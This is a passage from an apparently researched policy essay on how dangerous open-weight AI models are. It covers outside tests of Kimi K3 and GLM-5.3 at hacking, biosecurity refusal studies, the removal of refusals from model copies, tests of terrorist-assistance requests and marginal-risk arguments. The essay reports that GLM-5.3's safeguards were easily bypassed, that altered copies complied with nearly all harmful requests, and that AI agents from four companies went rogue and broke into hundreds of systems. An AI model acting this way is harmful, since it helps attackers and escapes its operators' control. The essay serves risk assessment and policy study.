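Outside tests do not always make open models look more dangerous. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20.

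The two institutes also had the model attempt a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

This assessment was preliminary. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 through its own service only a week earlier, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models had been tested on a wider range of tasks. They ran the network attack only ten times. An unfamiliar set-up can also lower a score substantially, as the Japanese experience with GLM-5.3 shows, though nothing in the published results suggests that this happened to Kimi K3.

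The gap, zero successes against 20 on the same 41 tasks, was still too large to dismiss as bad luck. But the choice of task matters. Moonshot later reported that Kimi K3 had taken control of the target program in a third of Moonshot's own exploitation tests, so V8 may be a harder target than most.

A model that trails the best closed models by a wide gap may also still have dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that, once given initial access, it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help. Their network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot could therefore cite the assessment as evidence that Kimi K3 added little to what the best closed models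 could do, but not that it lacked dangerous abilities. Even the first claim soon became outdated, since AISI found that the later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June on such networks.

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that outside tests can be done before a model's weights are released. The institutes published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which was possible because Moonshot had first offered the model as a service. Z.ai's two-week delay would have left enough time for a similar test of GLM-5.3 if the company had given independent evaluators access. A Chinese company might understandably hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American government agency, but it could choose testers elsewhere.

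### Biology has had less attention

The outside tests of GLM-5.3 by CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all concerned hacking, as did the joint test of Kimi K3. Few outside tests have measured what the newest open models can do in biology. Reflection AI's trial included Kimi K3, but the trial was small and had no control group.

Outside testers have examined closed models much more thoroughly. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the company's biological filters switched off. SecureBio ran four sets of written questions and two sets of computer-based tasks, including one in which the model operated specialist protein-design software. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They judged that it would probably be of limited help to novices, because it tended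 to give general direction instead of practical detail, but that it might still help experts plan. The testers also found that some apparent refusals contained usable parts of the answer, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight and closed models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, about 17 points more than Meta had measured for gpt-oss-120b. Different groups tested the two models, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the best open model of August 2025 was clearly behind the best closed one of April 2026. The two scores don't show how GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would perform.

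The broadest outside comparison concerns refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions by hand:

- 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 concern research that could be misused, which it would reserve for verified scientists.
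- 144 are harmless, though some come close to the line.

On the first two groups of questions combined, refusal rates ranged from under a tenth to almost 100%. A handful of closed models were the strictest, and the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the questions. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, so developers could make open models considerably more cautious without making them useless to students and scientists.

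Users can remove an open model's refusals, so the result mainly measures what an attacker with no technical skill would encounter. SecureBio had not yet tested how well the refusals resist attempts to bypass them. It also combined the two groups of dangerous questions, so its headline figure does not show how often the best open model refused the most dangerous ones.

SecureBio also concludes that strong safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is correct for any task an open model can handle, but not for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. SecureBio puts closed models about four months ahead of open ones.

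The refusal rates also changed during the three months SecureBio spent finishing the work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly 30% more after Google added a filter to its service, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious. A company can tighten a closed model this way after an outside test exposes a weakness, but it can't do the same to downloaded copies of an open model.

### What the testers stand to gain

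Anthropic and Z.ai compete for the same customers. In *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*, Shen (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a rival tool in July and offered promotions to attract developers, while Anthropic was responding to a claim that it had secretly tracked Chinese users. Anthropic would benefit if businesses or regulators saw downloadable models as unsafe. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement.

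This conflict matters more for some of Anthropic's findings than for others. Its result on hacking ability favours a competitor, since it found a free model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, about as capable as one that Anthropic had considered too capable for general release. Other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. Anthropic benefits most commercially from its finding that the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against its own Claude models. Irregular's report that GLM-5.3 refused no offensive task supports the part about GLM-5.3, although a model meant to permit authorised security testing might reasonably accept some simulated attacks. The part about Claude deserves more caution because it depends on Anthropic's own tests.

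The US government also has interests that could bias a test in either direction. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April memorandum on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), in which the White House argued that models copied this way only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". An official who believed this would expect Chinese models to do badly in thorough tests, while one who wanted tighter controls on Chinese AI would prefer them to look dangerous.

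CAISI's results do not fit either bias well. In July it found Kimi K3 far behind American models, but in September it gave GLM-5.3 a higher exploitation score than Z.ai had claimed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was also mixed, rating GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but with hacking ability like that of an Anthropic model from February. Z.ai's partners deserve at least as much scrutiny, since Z.ai chose them and worked with them on the launch.

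### Where independent testers agree

CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI each ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking that they had measured, but behind the best closed models. They differ mainly on how far behind. The table lists each estimate of the gap as the time since closed models first performed at that level.

| Tester | Open models tested | Estimated lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
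| UK AISI | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, specific tasks and seven months behind on long attacks across a network. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which may not weight those skills the same way as CAISI's tests. The larger figure may matter more to an attacker who wants a model to run an entire operation alone, and the smaller one to an expert who wants help with one difficult step.

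The testers do not contradict Z.ai about what its model can do. Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to defeat, and Irregular met no refusals. Z.ai has published no measurements that show otherwise. There is much less evidence about how GLM-5.3 would perform against a company that was watching its network, because Irregular used simulated networks and the Japanese institute attacked one browser component in isolation. Irregular tested the version that Z.ai released, so the three attacks completed in its tests are a minimum for what a retrained copy could do.

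## Modified copies and recorded misuse

The outside tests of GLM-5.3 measured the version that Z.ai published. Attackers can choose from many more versions, because other people alter open-weight models and publish the results. They remove refusals, train a model further on specialist material, merge the weights of several copies into one, or connect the model to tools such as a browser or a program that plans long tasks. Anyone can then modify these copies further, so the changes can build up over years.

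Project Naptime and the fine-tuning of gpt-oss showed that testing the original model sets no upper limit on what it can do once it is fine-tuned or given new tools. A developer can get a better estimate through adversarial fine-tuning, but this tests only the few copies that the developer made.

Suppose N teams seriously retrain a model, and each has a small chance p of pushing a dangerous skill past the level that would worry the developer. If the attempts are independent,

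chance that at least one copy passes that level = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 teams each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of extending a model's dangerous skill, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. A developer that made three such attempts before release would have about a 0.3% chance of discovering the problem. These numbers are only illustrative. Real teams reuse one another's methods, which lowers the chance, and most people who modify a model are not trying to extend a dangerous skill. Still, the few copies a developer tests are a poor guide to how dangerous the worst copy made by anyone will be.

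### METR's start-up example

A person who makes a dangerous copy of a model may have no bad intentions. In a footnote to its review of gpt-oss, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the weights for others to build on. That case fell outside OpenAI's threat model, and OpenAI had not asked METR to consider it.

OpenAI's simulated attacker had a seven-figure computing budget. A start-up might also have unpublished laboratory results, biologists to correct the model's answers, and a commercial reason to keep improving the model. The start-up would probably want the model to help with failed experiments, which is also where a novice trying to make a pathogen would be most likely to get stuck. Once the start-up publishes its weights, an attacker gets this work free and only has to remove any remaining refusals. The attacker's model could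 then be more capable than the budget OpenAI assumed would allow.

The start-up might not know that its copy was less safe than the original. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and they warn that standard evaluations often miss the change.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that no developer can simulate every company that might spend a year improving its model, and that a start-up is better placed to test its own product. The start-up could also have begun with another open model of similar ability, so the example weakens OpenAI's absolute claim about gpt-oss more than it weakens the marginal one. But OpenAI's safety commitments bind only OpenAI, so nobody can assume that the start-up would run the missing test.

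METR offered this as a hypothetical and did not name a company that had done it. It is still a more plausible source of a dangerous copy than a lone attacker with a million dollars to spend on training, because companies routinely adapt open models for specialist work.

### How many copies there are, and who tests them

In July 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face carried more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. That total includes both original releases and modified copies.

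In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, MIT AI safeguards researcher Stephen Casper said he had counted 7,000 open-weight models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. The count probably dates from 2025, because he also predicted that 2026 would be a big year for such models and their risks. StationLM, a site that analyses podcasts, later gave a figure of more than 8,000 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face in its notes on an interview with the lead writer of the second International AI Safety Report. This later figure is second-hand, and the two counts may use different definitions, so the difference between them does not reliably measure growth.

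If both 2025 figures covered the same kind of model, about one in thirty would have had its safeguards removed. That proportion is a poor measure of the danger, because one uncensored copy of a leading model could matter more than thousands of uncensored small ones. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded text-generation models, some were about 400 times larger than others.

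The label "uncensored" is also only the uploader's description. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, so some of these copies may answer every question, but many of them badly. However, the counts exclude private copies, and a serious attacker has no reason to publish a modified model.

Hardly anyone tests modified copies for dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues found that only one of ten major developers, OpenAI, described testing deliberately altered versions of its own model. Government institutes have mostly tested the best-known original releases. For most copies, the only available safety information therefore comes from the original developer and describes the unmodified model.

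### What models will tell a terrorist

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, reported a pilot test that included altered copies of models. The group graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each request sought help with some part of terrorist activity, and each model had one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions.

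The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Around a third of all responses, or about three-quarters of those that were not full refusals, gave useful help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

Models refused most often on the subjects that developers had most likely expected. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and some kinds of planning.

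Two of the 27 models were copies whose safety training other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the unaltered models, the gap between open and closed was much less clear. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Falcon3's ranking is good news for ordinary users, but its safety training offers little protection against someone who downloads an altered copy.

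The pilot is good evidence about whether the altered models comply with harmful requests, but weaker evidence about uplift. Tech Against Terrorism judged the answers' usefulness by comparing them with what automated web searches could gather. This is better than having no baseline, but nobody measured whether people did better with the answers. A model that complies with every request could still mislead a novice who relied on it. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and it tested only two altered copies, far too few to represent the thousands that exist.

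CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes a larger follow-up in which Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Three in five models failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

One dangerous answer could be serious enough to justify failing a model, but this rule makes the share of models that failed hard to interpret. Suppose a model faces 300 mass-casualty requests and has a 0.3% chance of answering each one fully. If its answers are independent, it has a 59% chance of failing. A copy that never refuses would get the same failing mark. The number of dangerous answers per model would be more informative.

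Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. It said it knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. That overlooks OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, but the complaint is fair for most other developers. The test would require few resources, but it would probably confirm what is already known about current models, which is that they can be made to stop refusing requests. Developers would learn more by also measuring how much dangerous ability remains afterwards.

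### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

Tests of modified models can't replace records of actual attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, used the public record to argue that critics had exaggerated the danger of open models with strong hacking skills. In his October 2026 post *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had by all measures reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. Yet more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed".

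Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. In his view, those who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were likely to be wrong.

Lambert (2026) revisited his argument at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after the discovery of a run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". He wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" more precisely and given more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

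Lambert is right that some of the predictions were dramatic. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. If "disaster" meant the rapid collapse of essential services, a month without such a collapse is some evidence against his prediction. Anthropic's warning is much harder to refute this way, because the company said that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe" and set no deadline.

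The comparison with an April leak is the weakest part of the argument. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If attackers had obtained the Mythos weights in April, the makers of that software would not yet have known about many of those flaws. A quiet September after that head start is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

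A month is also a short time to look for harm. An attacker with a model that can write attack code still needs a target, a way in and a plan for making money. Lambert mentions an Epoch AI experiment that used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to lure victims to the page. Lambert takes this as a reason for calm, since harm needs several things to go wrong at once. It is equally a reason to expect a delay between a model's release and the first attacks that depend on it.

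### The rise in attacks reported in November

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that companies were finding and fixing far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

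The rise had therefore already begun when Lambert wrote that little had changed, but he did not necessarily overlook anything. The public record for any recent month is incomplete because victims need time to notice and report an attack, and agencies need time to see a pattern in the reports.

The NCSC made the second announcement in a post on its website, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as blaming the wide availability of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack. Developers originally designed them for authorised security testing. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's computers.

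The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. An attacker who combines such a framework with an open model has a system that the model's developer probably never tested, even if neither part is new.

The NCSC stressed that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It wrote that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not typically get already, but also called the frameworks "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift consists of speed, persistence and low cost. For example, an attacker who can search a thousand companies for a forgotten password in the time it once took to search ten is much more capable, even without learning a new technique.

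The attacks look like the acceleration Lambert described, which supports part of his case. They also undermine any claim that a model adds no risk simply because attackers could already do the same things by hand. Meta's rule of counting only "net new" outcomes would not easily capture this kind of harm, since each attack was possible before.

### Why nobody can tell which model was used

The NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together, and Martin named no model when reporting its statement. The statement is therefore good evidence that open models are part of the problem, but not of how large a part. Without open models, some of the attackers would presumably have bought access from resellers. The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but that timing is weak evidence because the hacking frameworks were spreading at the same time.

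An attack leaves traces of the commands that reached the victim's computers. Investigators may be able to identify the framework from these traces, but they can rarely identify the model that chose the commands. A company that runs a closed model can search its own records for suspicious accounts, but the developer of an open model may have no record of someone who runs it on a private computer.

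*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents belonging to four American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went rogue and broke into hundreds of computer systems run by businesses and governments. These break-ins are far better documented than any harm from GLM-5.3, and someone defending open releases could cite that difference. But the companies involved could examine what their own systems had done. The lack of comparable records for open models may reflect fewer incidents, poorer record-keeping or both.

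The attacks that defenders notice are also unlikely to be representative. The NCSC described the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be stealthier. A skilled group that used an open model to find an unknown flaw and then exploited it quietly would be least likely to appear in the agency's figures. Lambert observed that nobody had publicly traced serious attacks to GLM-5.3. This rules out obvious, widespread damage that investigators could link to the model, but not considerable use of it by attackers.

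### Terrorist use and the missing biological attack

Records of terrorist use are even sparser. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, since some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. The totals also do not separate open models from closed ones. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the militant group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations, which makes it hard to argue that terrorist groups have no interest in the technology.

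*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an uncensored open model is cheap and adaptable, and no provider can close the user's account. The disagreement is partly about reliability. Small uncensored models are easy to run but often wrong. The largest ones are too big for a home computer, although a hosting company could offer a copy to anyone with an account.

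Neither side can settle the biological question by pointing out that no major AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Strictly speaking, it is evidence, but for a rare event it is very weak evidence. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

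chance of no attack = e^(−λT)

About 16 months passed between the release of gpt-oss in August 2025 and December 2026. If open models caused one biological attack every ten years on average, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing none in that time. With 95% confidence, seeing no attacks would rule out only rates above roughly 2.2 a year, since at lower rates the chance of seeing none is more than 5%, and a much lower rate would still be a catastrophe.

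The calculation favors the developers because it assumes that an attack could follow a release immediately. A biological attacker would first have to acquire materials and learn the laboratory work, and the strongest open models are only a few months old. Hackers make many attempts every day and can start within hours of downloading a model. A long period without recorded misuse would therefore be far more reassuring about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, if investigators could tell which attacks involved open models.

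### The Belfer Center's predictions

With no past catastrophe to study, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) try to describe the first one in advance. Their paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

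Casper told Pazzanese that a major event would mean a terrorist incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The group borrowed these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Casper said the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

That prediction is sensible, but it is less specific to open models than it may sound. It mainly rules out an attack planned with a well-protected closed model. An attack planned with a badly protected commercial chatbot would confirm it just as well as one planned with an uncensored copy of Kimi K3, so a correct prediction would not by itself show that publishing weights had been a mistake.

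Attackers may have reason to choose either open or closed models. Someone who needs help that closed models refuse can get it from an open model without being monitored. But many would-be attackers have little technical skill and would probably start with whatever chatbot they already use, and the best closed models are still months ahead of open ones. The choice depends on how well closed developers enforce their safeguards, so open models should become more attractive to attackers as those safeguards improve, even if the open models themselves do not change.

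This prediction should be easier to check than most claims about hacking, because police often seize suspects' phones and computers after a physical attack, and these may hold chat records or the model itself. If the attackers rented access to a large uncensored model, the hosting company might have records too. Tech Against Terrorism wants such companies to check customers who run altered models at scale. These checks would not stop someone with enough hardware of their own, but the newest open models are too large for most individuals to run without a host.

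## How much one more release adds to the risk

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little to what they can do. This is the best argument open-weight developers have, because most criticisms of their tests don't refute it. A developer can admit that its biology questions were crude and its hacking agent lacked good tools, and still be right that withholding the model would protect nobody.

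In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this argument into a method for judging how much risk an open model adds to that from closed models and older technology, after allowing for existing defences. They applied it to seven kinds of misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, and found that earlier studies had rarely measured the added risk rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, likewise considers safety frameworks most valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Critics therefore also have to compare an open model with the alternatives, because showing that it will explain something dangerous proves little if many other models will do the same.

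OpenAI gave the comparison with rival models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues explain that this was because the company could do little about an open model after publishing it. That reason could just as easily support a stricter test of how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, since a developer needs to know this more when it cannot correct a mistake.

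### The benefits of openness

The case for publishing also rests on what people would lose if developers withheld the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, accepts several of the claimed benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) mentions that organisations can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own tasks, and rely on them because no provider can change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

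The best example of defensive use is a real incident reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during what the outlet calls OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Both points seem right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a model to work in an emergency, which most ransomware victims lack.

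The argument about competition concerns price and independence. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that the best open model is three points behind the leading closed model and costs 60% as much. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight AI itself.

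Developers should measure these benefits in the same way as the risks, and not weigh all the benefits of openness against only the marginal risk of one release. If attackers gain little from a new model because they can download a similar one, defenders and researchers gain little for the same reason. Some of Mozilla's best examples, such as a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone, do not need anything close to the most capable models.

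### Ten small steps

Suppose everyone agrees that a developer may publish a model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of some dangerous skill. The best open model scores 40. If each new release uses the full allowance, then

best open score after n releases = 40 + 3n

After ten releases the score is 70. Every release passed, but the last model is 30 points more capable than the first baseline, and nobody decided that a score of 70 was acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look incrementally safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compares this to a frog that does not notice the water heating up.

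Statistical error makes the problem worse. Meta's virology scores for Code World Model had margins of error of six to eight points. With margins that wide, a 3-point step would have been too small to detect, and each developer could honestly have reported no measurable difference from the previous model. The example also resembles real releases, since the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points in SecureBio's tests.

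Some progress comes in large steps, though. In the Japanese institute's corrected tests, GLM-5.3 scored 31 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, so that one release added as much as all ten releases in the example combined. A rule limiting the size of each step would at least have flagged it. Small steps are harder to police because no single developer has done anything that looks reckless.

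A developer needs a fixed baseline to judge whether the total danger is acceptable, and a moving one, which includes models already released, to judge how much difference its own decision makes. A fixed baseline counts all the risk added since some date, such as 2023. Meta's 2026 framework uses a similar baseline, which is what people could do without general-purpose AI. But once someone has published a dangerous model, every later model of similar ability fails a test against a fixed baseline, even if it adds no risk.

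### What the comparison takes for granted

A finding that a model is no worse than its rivals is only as informative as the tests done on those rivals. Meta defended Code World Model partly by comparing it with gpt-oss, and OpenAI defended gpt-oss partly by comparing it with DeepSeek R1. Both defenses therefore depend partly on R1, whose technical report mentioned none of the safety measures that Casper and colleagues looked for.

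The argument that a new release adds little risk can still be valid if the older release was a mistake. But a developer that concludes from it that its model poses no catastrophic risk is assuming that the earlier models were safe to release. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, requiring that they be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. But railways have accident records going back generations, while the open models used as baselines have often been public for only a few months. GovAI adds that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

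A second model can add risk even if it scores the same as the first. According to GovAI, when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, the risk of misuse stays the same only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the dangerous model that already exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

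An example shows why the third condition matters. Suppose an existing open model finds 60% of the flaws in a set of programs and can exploit 30% of those it finds, while a new model finds 30% and can exploit 60% of those. Their average scores are the same. An attacker using either model alone can find and exploit 18% of the flaws, but one who finds flaws with the existing model and exploits them with the new one can reach 36%, if the two skills are independent. A developer therefore has to show that its model adds little on each important skill, rather than on average.

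Capability scores also don't measure price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. These estimates use advertised prices, and the real costs may differ. Still, a model with no new abilities could add considerable risk by making an existing ability cheap to use.

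### When one developer holds back

Developers reply that holding back a model achieves little if others release theirs. Özcan and colleagues, who favour tighter rules for open releases, accept that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

The reply is strongest for a developer whose model is weaker than open-weight models already available. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives Ergo a score of 323 on an index of general ability, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had published 27 days earlier. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger model. Amazon would still need to check whether Ergo is better at some particular dangerous skill, but the presumption favours release.

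The reply is much weaker for the developer with the most capable open-weight model. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody could download a model as good at hacking, so withholding the weights would have kept that ability out of attackers' hands until another developer caught up. Even a few months' delay can be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can run similarly capable models without safeguards.

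Whether other developers would follow also matters. If three companies each release a model because the other two will, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing, even though the three together could have prevented any such release. GovAI gives the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

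OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in its safety framework. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it promises to keep them "more protective than the other AI developer" to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI could hardly keep that promise if it published its model's weights and the rival model was also open, because users could remove the safeguards from both.

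### Choosing the yardstick

Whether a release adds much risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171.

| Yardstick | How GLM-5.3 compared | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The best open models | 52% on ExploitBench in Japan's corrected test, against 21% for GLM-5.2 there and 32% for Kimi K3 in a US–UK test | It added a great deal |
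| The best closed models | 160 on Epoch AI's index, against 171 | It added nothing new |
| The internet without AI | Not measured directly, but the model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, which a search engine cannot do | It probably added a great deal |

The risk added by a release should be measured against whatever the attacker would otherwise have used. A closed model counts only to the extent that attackers can get it to help them. The simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues used on GLM-5.3 worked 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on the protected Claude models. If other closed models were equally well protected, the best open model would be the fair comparison. But closed models will help with many security tasks that look legitimate, and illegal resellers offer access to them. The answer for hacking is therefore somewhere between the first two rows.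 For detailed help with biological weapons, which the strictest closed models nearly always refuse, it is closer to the first.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify whether the baseline for marginal risk includes other AI models. It recommends that developers specify this and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

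### How far open models trail

A developer that measures its models against closed ones relies on the gap between open and closed models. Moonshot does this in aiming not to extend the frontier of hacking ability. Epoch AI estimated that since January 2026 the best open model had trailed the best closed one by four months on average in general ability. In October it estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in hacking. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the hacking scores come from only a few tests.

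Raschka's December figures are the most recent. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is narrowest on the day of a strong release and widens until the next, so a developer can make it look larger by waiting to measure it.

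By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was more capable overall than any closed model that had been public for longer than about two months. This does not contradict Moonshot's claim to be behind closed models at least three months old, because that claim was about hacking. AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched a June model at hacking, which implies a gap of about five months. Because the gap differs by skill, a developer that claims to be behind a rival has to name the skill as well as the rival.

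The choice of test also affects the estimate. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open models train towards the public tests, or that the questions have leaked into their training data. All these comparisons also leave out companies' unreleased models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

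The danger from open models can grow even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. AISI found that the gap in hacking broadly held during 2026 while openly available models became more capable. A rule that an open model must stay a few months behind the best closed one would therefore allow the release of an open model with any ability, as long as a closed model had it first.

### Greenblatt's estimate

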